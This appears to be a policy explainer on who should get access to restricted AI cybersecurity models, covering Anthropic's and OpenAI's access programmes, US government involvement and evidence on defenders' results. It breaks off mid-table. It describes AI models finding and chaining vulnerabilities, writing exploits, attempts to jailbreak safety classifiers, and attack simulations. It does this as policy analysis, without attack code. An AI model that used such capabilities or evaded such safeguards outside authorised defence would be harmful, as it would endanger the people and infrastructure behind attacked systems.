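# Should regulators mandate access to powerful AI security tools?

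## What are restricted AI security tools, and how are they released?

A restricted AI security tool is an AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software, and that its developer supplies only to organisations or people that the developer or a government has approved. This kind of release became prominent on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, gave its strongest model to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on the market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, widened its own programme a week later. These models are general-purpose, and the skill at reading and writing code that makes them useful to programmers also makes them good at breaking programs. Banks, hospitals, power companies and governments all depend on software that such a model could attack or help to repair, so regulators now have to consider who gets access. They could leave that choice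 to developers or require developers to supply the tools more widely.

### A flaw, an exploit and a repair

OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security, and it is used in firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years its code contained a bug that let anyone crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the bug shortly before the company reported it in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

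A mistake like this is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It was also a zero-day, because OpenBSD's maintainers did not know about it and so had had no time to fix it. An attacker could have written a short program to make the connection that crashes the machine. Such a program is an exploit, which is working code or a set of steps that uses a vulnerability to break into a system or damage it. Anthropic instead reported the flaw to the maintainers, who issued a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only the users who install it, so an attacker could still crash a firewall that hasn't been updated.

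The search for the flaw would have been the same whoever ordered it. Security specialists call such a skill dual-use, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes all of cybersecurity that way. Even an exploit may be needed by a defender (anyone whose work is to protect systems, from a software maker to a water utility) to check that a patch works. A developer therefore cannot make its model safe by forbidding one obviously criminal type of request, and has to ask who is making the request and whose system it involves.

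### Project Glasswing: a closed list of partners

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because, it said, AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, Anthropic cited a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Anthropic did not plan to sell the model generally until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it gave selected defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing.

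Published figures for the size of the project range from about 40 to more than 200, and Anthropic's own posts account for most of the spread. The April announcement named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device and chip makers Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. That makes a little over 50 recipients, which agrees with the "roughly 50 initial partners" in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The figure of about 40 in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) probably leaves out the named partners. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to approximately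 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The new organisations still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, so fewer than 200 may have been using it at that date.

There was no general application form. Anthropic chose the partners, although maintainers of open-source software (free, shared code often looked after by volunteers) could ask for access through a separate programme. For the June expansion, Anthropic looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few partners in April. Anthropic worked with the US government on the expansion. Organisations left out spent two months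 lobbying the company to let them in, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Partners could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code, to test finished programs without seeing the source, and to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Since June, Anthropic has kept the traffic on all models of this class for 30 days to look for misuse.

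The list was meant to give defenders a head start, which is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' access to a similar one. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. The head start is useful only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities.

### Trusted Access for Cyber: identity checks and levels

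OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. On 14 April, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. The company wanted to use clear, objective criteria to determine who gets access, and thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

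Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that individuals verify their identity online with a photograph of a government-issued identity document, which a company called Persona processes. Businesses request team access through their OpenAI representative, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. Approved users get the ordinary models with fewer refusals on security questions. For the top level, which in April meant a special model named GPT-5.4-Cyber, applicants had to fill in another form, and OpenAI began with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less than GPT-5.4 and can take apart compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, to look for weaknesses without the source code. Access to the lower level therefore depends mostly on objective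 criteria, while OpenAI still chooses who gets the top level.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how the levels of access differed by May, using a critical, already public flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declines to write a working exploit and offers harmless substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version a site is running. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was then giving in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, builds the attack routine and tries it successfully on a local test service.

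OpenAI continued to block even verified users at the middle level from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. From 1 June it required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a phishing-resistant login, and it monitored GPT-5.5-Cyber for misuse. Customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data may face limits, because the company then cannot see what they are doing.

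OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 itself on general sale in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic declined to do the same with Mythos Preview. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad deployment of its current models, and expected versions of them to suffice for more powerful models to come. Anthropic wrote as late as 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities. Each company was judging its own model, so the disagreement does not show which was right. The companies also restricted different things. Anthropic withheld the whole model, while OpenAI mainly withheld permission, since it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. A duty that applied only to unreleased models would therefore have covered Mythos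 Preview but not GPT-5.5, although both companies were limiting access to security work.

### Fable and Mythos: a public model and its restricted twin

On 9 June, a week after saying that adequate safeguards did not yet exist, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. It could do so because it had accepted strong but imprecise safeguards. It also gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

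Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what passes between user and model. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks with flagged requests blocked outright, the model made no progress. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Anthropic tested evasion separately by offering a bounty to outside hackers, and over 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first trial.

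Everyone who already had access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to add other users in consultation with the US government. The price fell to $10 and $50 per million tokens. The 30-day retention rule applied to both models, and Anthropic promised to log each time an employee looked at the data and not to train new models on it. Later in June, a US export control directive took both models out of service temporarily.

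Outsiders lose much less under the twin arrangement than under a closed list. A bank without Mythos 5 could use Fable 5 for almost everything. The exception was security work, and Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs told Axios that the cautious settings would also divert some legitimate defensive work to the weaker model.

### The programmes in late 2026

In October Anthropic gave up the closed list as a separate scheme. It already ran a Cyber Verification Program, under which vetted security teams had looser safeguards on its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into that programme and divided the result into three tiers, a change that Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported after Glasswing partners had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. All three tiers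 include Mythos models. The newest, Mythos 5.2, appeared on 9 November beside its public twin Fable 5.2, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records. The rules in force at the start of December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, are these:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
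| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and offensive tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An independent researcher shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to test them) must also prove that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also prove that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.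 A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. Anthropic thinks most operators of critical infrastructure belong in the Defense tier, so running a power grid is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

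Anthropic will reject some applicants regardless of the documents they provide. According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. After approval, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

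Monitoring also depends on stored data here, and members must let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. From 15 December, even Defense members must use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived access keys, which a thief could copy.

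Access has widened considerably since April. Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations, nearly all chosen by Anthropic. A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in two days. But users of the same model may now be able to do different things with it, because their access tier determines what the safeguards allow. Anthropic's system has also come to resemble OpenAI's, with identity checks for the lowest tier and case-by-case decisions for the highest.

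### What "access" can mean

Access under these programmes takes at least four forms, which carry different risks. People who argue about the programmes often treat access as something an organisation either has or lacks.

Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber and the Cyber Verification Program all let people use the model, which means typing instructions to it and reading its replies. The user decides what to examine, so a dishonest or careless user can steer the model towards an attack.

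An organisation may instead receive the model's findings. Anthropic sent OpenBSD's maintainers the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so they did not need an account with Anthropic. On 8 October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, repeated scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). Recipients get reports and proposed patches, but they do not control the search and still have to check and install the patches.

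A service built on the model lies between these. Since 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their own code and returns each suspected flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers cannot talk to Mythos through it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour comes with direct access, and that the danger is much lower if users can receive only a specific output such as a patch or an alert. Other firms can also build such services, but Anthropic must approve each one separately. A security company's staff may run the model on a client's systems and hand over a finished report that they have reviewed. The company may also sell a defensive product whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw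 output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Public evaluators need access to measure how dangerous a model might be, rather than to repair their own software. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable 5's safeguards for this reason. An evaluator may need to see a model before its release and with its protections removed, which would make no sense for a hospital or a bank.

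An access mandate would legally require a developer to supply others with a tool, its findings or a service built on it, on set terms. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have written the admission rules for their programmes themselves, though the US government has taken part in some of Anthropic's decisions. A mandate could aim for equal access, which gives everyone in a defined class the same terms and timing, or broad access, which reaches many kinds of recipient but may treat them differently. Trusted Access for Cyber is broad but unequal, because a lone researcher and an infrastructure operator can both join but do not get the same model. A rule that every electricity company in a country must receive the same scanning service on the same day would provide equal but quite narrow access.

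## Who decides who gets access?

At first, developers decided largely on their own who could use restricted security tools, but since June 2026 the US government has claimed a part in those decisions. A good decision depends on whether the applicant could use the tool safely and how many other people an attack on that applicant would harm. A rejected organisation will also want to know why it was rejected and whether anyone else can review the decision.

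### Choosing defenders by ability and importance

The most developed method for choosing recipients, differential access, dates from 2025. It means shaping who may use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It is advice to developers and has no legal force. It starts from the premise that developers usually ask how criminals might abuse a capability and seldom ask which defenders could safely adopt it. Withholding the capability from everyone is also risky, because hostile states and criminals may steal a strong model, build their own, or use a freely available one that is nearly as good, leaving defenders unprepared.

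The method offers three approaches, which get stricter as models get more capable. For less capable models, a developer should *promote access*, for instance by offering discounts to defenders or by publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For more capable models, it should *manage access* by checking who users are and allowing trusted users to do more than the public. For the most dangerous models, such as one that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, it should *deny by default*, admitting only a few defenders or, in the extreme case, only itself and governments. The developer can still test other organisations' systems for them. Project Glasswing in April came close to deny by default. OpenAI's programme and Anthropic's present tiers are forms of managed access.

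To pick an approach, a developer first measures the model's skill at different kinds of task, using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute. The scale runs from 0 for no skill, through 4 for a human expert, to 6 for a well-resourced state. If a model scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another, the developer should base its restrictions on the 5. The developer then sets a goal, and a narrow goal makes it much easier to choose recipients. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" could justify access for almost anyone, whereas catching flaws while programmers are still writing the code points to open-source developers and the platforms they work on. Next, the developer assesses the candidates and chooses one of the three approaches. Finally, it sets up pricing, training, identity checks and monitoring.

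Candidates are assessed on their maturity and criticality. *Maturity* is an organisation's ability to use the tool safely, which covers its own security and its capacity to fit AI into its work. *Criticality* is an organisation's importance to others, either because much of the digital world relies on its products or because it keeps an essential service running.

A large software maker such as Microsoft does well on both. More than 1.4 billion active devices use its software, and Windows runs on about 73% of the world's desktop computers, so one fix can protect many people. Microsoft also has the specialists to check what a model finds and the means to distribute patches. In the method's sample scheme, a company like this gets the full model with minimal safeguards. Its reach also calls for caution, because spies would gain a great deal by breaking in and taking over its access to the model.

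A small water utility is harder to place. It scores well on importance because its town depends on it, but it may have no staff who understand AI, and its pumps may run on decades-old control systems with no internet connection. It might also fail the minimum requirements, which include moderately good security, a process for supervising use of the model and a record of resolving incidents. Under the method, critical organisations with little capacity are among the first priorities, but only those that meet the minimum should get advanced capabilities. The proposed solution is for the developer to give the capabilities to the security firm or equipment manufacturer that already serves the utility, or to offer a finished service that needs little expertise to use. This is reasonable, but it protects only utilities that have such a supplier and can pay for it.

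The utility may not need the strongest model. In 2020, Iranian attackers got into Israeli water systems through remote-control interfaces that the operators had left exposed with weak login checks, without exploiting a major software vulnerability. A tool that listed every connected device and flagged risky settings would probably have helped more than a model that excels at finding zero-days.

Independent security researchers are the opposite case because they can use the tool well but don't run anything society depends on. They come second in priority. They would also be among the first to lose access if a new model proved much more dangerous, because there are so many of them and no single organisation supervises them.

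All of this leaves the decision to the developer, which may have a stake in the result. One suggestion in the method is that an independent body could vet applicants instead, particularly when an applicant competes with the developer. Such competition already exists, since Anthropic sells its own code-scanning service and also decides which other firms may build services on Mythos.

### The executive order of June 2026

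The US government set out a different procedure on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed federal officials to design, within 60 days, a process that developers could choose to join.

The process begins with a classified benchmark that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. Officials also had to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer may ask for that decision while still building the model. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer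 and the government jointly select the partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets a period only for the government, with no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's, so it does not guarantee defenders a head start over attackers who would simply buy the public version. Under the earlier differential access method, developers might agree to give major software makers a 90-day window to search their own systems with a new tool.

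The length of that period was disputed before the signing. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A shorter period gets the model to defenders sooner but leaves officials less time to test it.

The order says almost nothing about how to choose partners. It states the purpose of early access, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it does not list criteria, require anyone to publish the partners' names, or say who prevails if the developer and the government disagree. Another section tells the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models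 "where appropriate". These are the organisations that score high on importance and low on ability. But the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a utility that receives nothing cannot rely on it to demand access.

Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The legal journal Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed such a scheme anyway without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats the clause as the most important in the order because it rules out an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. But the article also argues that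 the same section lays the groundwork for a mandatory scheme. It creates a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory scheme would need.

### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's two newest models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of launching it generally as planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the administration.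 The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion in June.

The GPT-5.6 launch is the clearest public example of the government taking part in the choice of partners, but accounts of its role differ. OpenAI said that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI's wording could mean that officials only saw the list or that they could remove names from it, which would give them much more control. The argument that this amounts to licensing is also partly an inference, since OpenAI complied and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. But a company that cannot tell whether refusing is safe will probably treat a request as an order. It also lacks the protections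 that a real licensing system would normally offer, such as written conditions and a way to challenge a denial.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they presented it to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

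The administration decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. The public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, where the threshold lies, who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government could be one. In June, officials had already told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

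Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it applies to closed-source models, whose developers don't release the parameters, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a high-security environment that logs all access. The developer's own employees may face limits on using the model during the review.

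Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and Nolan's sources disagreed about who gains from that. Open-weight developers avoid a review that could delay them, which helps those trying to catch up with the leaders, but customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American process would have had little influence over those anyway.

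Excluding open-weight models makes sense if the aim is to control who uses a model, because a developer cannot take an open-weight model back once people have downloaded it. It makes less sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start, because the developer could still let hospitals and software companies use the model for a month before publishing it. Early access would arguably be more valuable to defenders here than with a closed model, since attackers get the same model on publication day and can remove any safeguards.

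Smaller developers complained mainly about the secrecy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left them and open-source developers out of the previews. Developers who had not been briefed had to decide whether to join a process without having read its terms. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let the companies shape their own regulation. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for national security or confidentiality, but they wanted it to publish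 the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had read it. No public version appears to have come out by early December. The administration has also added other voluntary arrangements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord with the president in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to put the accord into practice. It may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That organisation could write common admission rules for every developer's programme,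 though nobody has announced that it will.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Until it finishes, the government will continue to choose partners under the June order and the unpublished framework.

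### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Developers can act quickly. Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing on the day the president signed an order giving officials another 60 days to design a process. Delay matters when the advantage is temporary. If the head start lasts the six to twelve months that Anthropic expected, a full 30-day government review would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of it while other defenders wait. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the GPT-5.6 partners did not wait for such a review, as far as the public knows, and the general public got the model only 12 days after they did.

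A developer also knows its model best. It has tested the model for months, knows which safeguards fail, and can see in its logs when a customer starts behaving oddly. Government officials who have 30 days and a benchmark to assess the model will know less about it, but they may know much more about the applicants. An intelligence agency can recognise a front company that has valid registration papers, and an energy regulator knows which substations a region cannot do without. This argument supports dividing the work between developers and government more than it supports leaving the choice to developers, and Anthropic already reviews applicants for its highest tier together with the government.

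Liability is an argument both for and against letting developers decide who gets access. A developer that admits a criminal may face lawsuits and will face bad publicity, so it has good reason to vet carefully. If officials had picked the same customer, the developer could blame them, and a victim might struggle to hold either responsible. But a developer is far less likely to be held liable when criminals attack a hospital that it turned away. It will therefore tend to refuse doubtful applicants even where access would do more good than harm, and small utilities tend to look doubtful on paper.

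### The case for public selection, and the problem of secrecy

The main argument for having a public body choose who gets access is legitimacy. Access to these models affects who gets hacked, and the people affected did not choose Anthropic's or OpenAI's managers and cannot remove them. Organisations outside Glasswing could only lobby Anthropic. A statute can require a public body to publish its criteria, apply them equally to the developer's customers and competitors, give reasons for a refusal and defend its decisions in court. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress and co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight of AI should sit in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

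The order's process has none of these features as far as outsiders can tell. At present the companies disclose more about how they choose than the government does:

| | Anthropic's programme | The federal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for applicants | Published for each tier | Unpublished |
| Who chooses | Anthropic, together with the government for the highest tier | Developer and government together |
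| What makes a model subject to it | Anthropic's own judgement | Classified threshold, applied by the NSA director |
| Position of someone who loses out | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion | The order creates no enforceable right |

A bank can read Anthropic's requirements for access to its model and work towards them, but the federal framework has no published requirements for becoming a trusted partner. A bank refused under either system cannot count on an independent review. The legitimacy argument is sound, but it applies to a public process with rules and review, which the United States does not yet have.

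Secrecy also makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. No evidence has emerged that officials have chosen partners this way, but without a list or criteria, an outsider could not detect it. A developer can also show favouritism by admitting its best customers first. Joint selection would limit both dangers if each side could expose the other, but a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to complain in public.

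Some of the secrecy is justified. If the government published the benchmark's tasks, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities the NSA fears most. A public list of partners would show thieves where to look for the model, although Anthropic accepted that risk for its launch partners in April. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners, the number of applicants accepted and refused in each sector, and the procedure for contesting a refusal without creating these risks or revealing how a model attacks a computer. Reviewers with security clearances could check individual decisions against the classified material.

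## Does access make defenders safer?

Access to a restricted model protects people only if someone repairs the flaws it finds, regardless of who chooses the recipients. Since April 2026, this has worked well at organisations that own their code and employ engineers to fix it, but much less well for open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers and receive reports faster than they can act on them. Published results hardly cover hospitals and utilities, which mostly run software that other people wrote.

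### From a finding to an installed patch

The model first produces a candidate, which is a suspected vulnerability with an explanation of how an attacker might use it. Someone then has to triage the candidate, which means reproducing the fault, deciding whether an attacker could reach that part of the program, and judging how serious the damage would be. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the software's maintainers and publishes the details only after an agreed embargo period. Anthropic follows the industry's usual terms, which are 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. After receiving the report, the maintainers write, test and release a patch, and every user has to install it.

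Publishing a patch can raise the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it yet, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw and exploit it.

Mythos Preview speeds up finding vulnerabilities far more than it speeds up the steps that follow. In May, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

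### What Mythos can find

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of independent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that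 a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

A defender with permission to attack its own network could use the same skill to find the weak points first. But the simulated networks had no staff defending them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way into the network. The tests also stopped at the break-in, so they do not show whether a defender could have repaired the weaknesses in time.

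According to Anthropic, about 50 Glasswing partners used the model on real software and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in roughly the first month, with most partners finding hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 rated high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders cannot check the 10,000 figure because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to update. Anthropic also did not publish a matching total for repairs.

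Firefox is the best-documented case because its maker, Mozilla, also published the repairs. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as opening a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, requiring unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

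Mozilla had prepared for this. It ran many temporary virtual machines in parallel, and in each one the model searched a single file for bugs. The model had to write a test that triggered each bug, which filtered out most of the speculative reports. Staff then removed duplicates, ranked the remaining bugs, and wrote and reviewed the patches. More than 100 people contributed code.

An attacker would usually have to combine any one of the 271 flaws with others to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in an isolated process. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to test which flaws would work. Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times more flaws with Mythos Preview than it had in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

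### Do defenders need the restricted model?

Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws and so has an interest in the answer. In April, for *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested whether cheap models could spot the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, that let a stranger take complete control of a machine over the network. Fort showed eight models only the faulty function, explained what it did, and told them that one of its values came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, less than a hundredth of Mythos Preview's price.

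So a defender who is already looking at the right piece of code doesn't need a restricted model to see what is wrong with it. Fort's test doesn't show whether the small models would have found that piece among the many thousands in an operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this objection, which Fort had already acknowledged.

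A reader then suggested giving the models the repaired version of the function. Fort ran six of them three times on each version. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one correctly judged the repaired code safe in all three runs, and three reported a flaw in it every time. A model that reports flaws in safe code would overwhelm its users with false reports if they ran it on a whole operating system. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was also much harder for the small models. Only one of eight worked out the full chain of errors, and another declared the code secure.

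Later tests came closer to a real search. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that goes through a codebase without anyone choosing the function first. Small models repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with this scanner. An independent rerun by clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, covered about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, though a second run cast doubt on that result. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, narrowing the search greatly helped Opus 4.6 find one flaw. It failed all eight tests when it had to read a whole file but picked out the right function in seven of eight when it examined functions one at a time. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes new zero-days found with publicly sold Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1, using software that guided the models through the search.

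None of these tests compared how many flaws each model finds in the same code for the same money, which is what a defender would want to know before buying. But they show that an organisation without Mythos can find real flaws with public models and good tooling. The gap between Mythos and public models is probably wider for writing exploits. Mythos split its FreeBSD attack across 15 network requests to get around a size limit. None of Fort's small models proposed this, although some suggested other, untested ways around the limit. A defender who mainly wants to find and fix flaws needs to write exploits less often.

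### Where repairs slow down

Mozilla found and fixed flaws in its own program. Anthropic has also scanned open-source software that other people maintain, where the numbers fall sharply at each step. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). They include findings from other Claude models.

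| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
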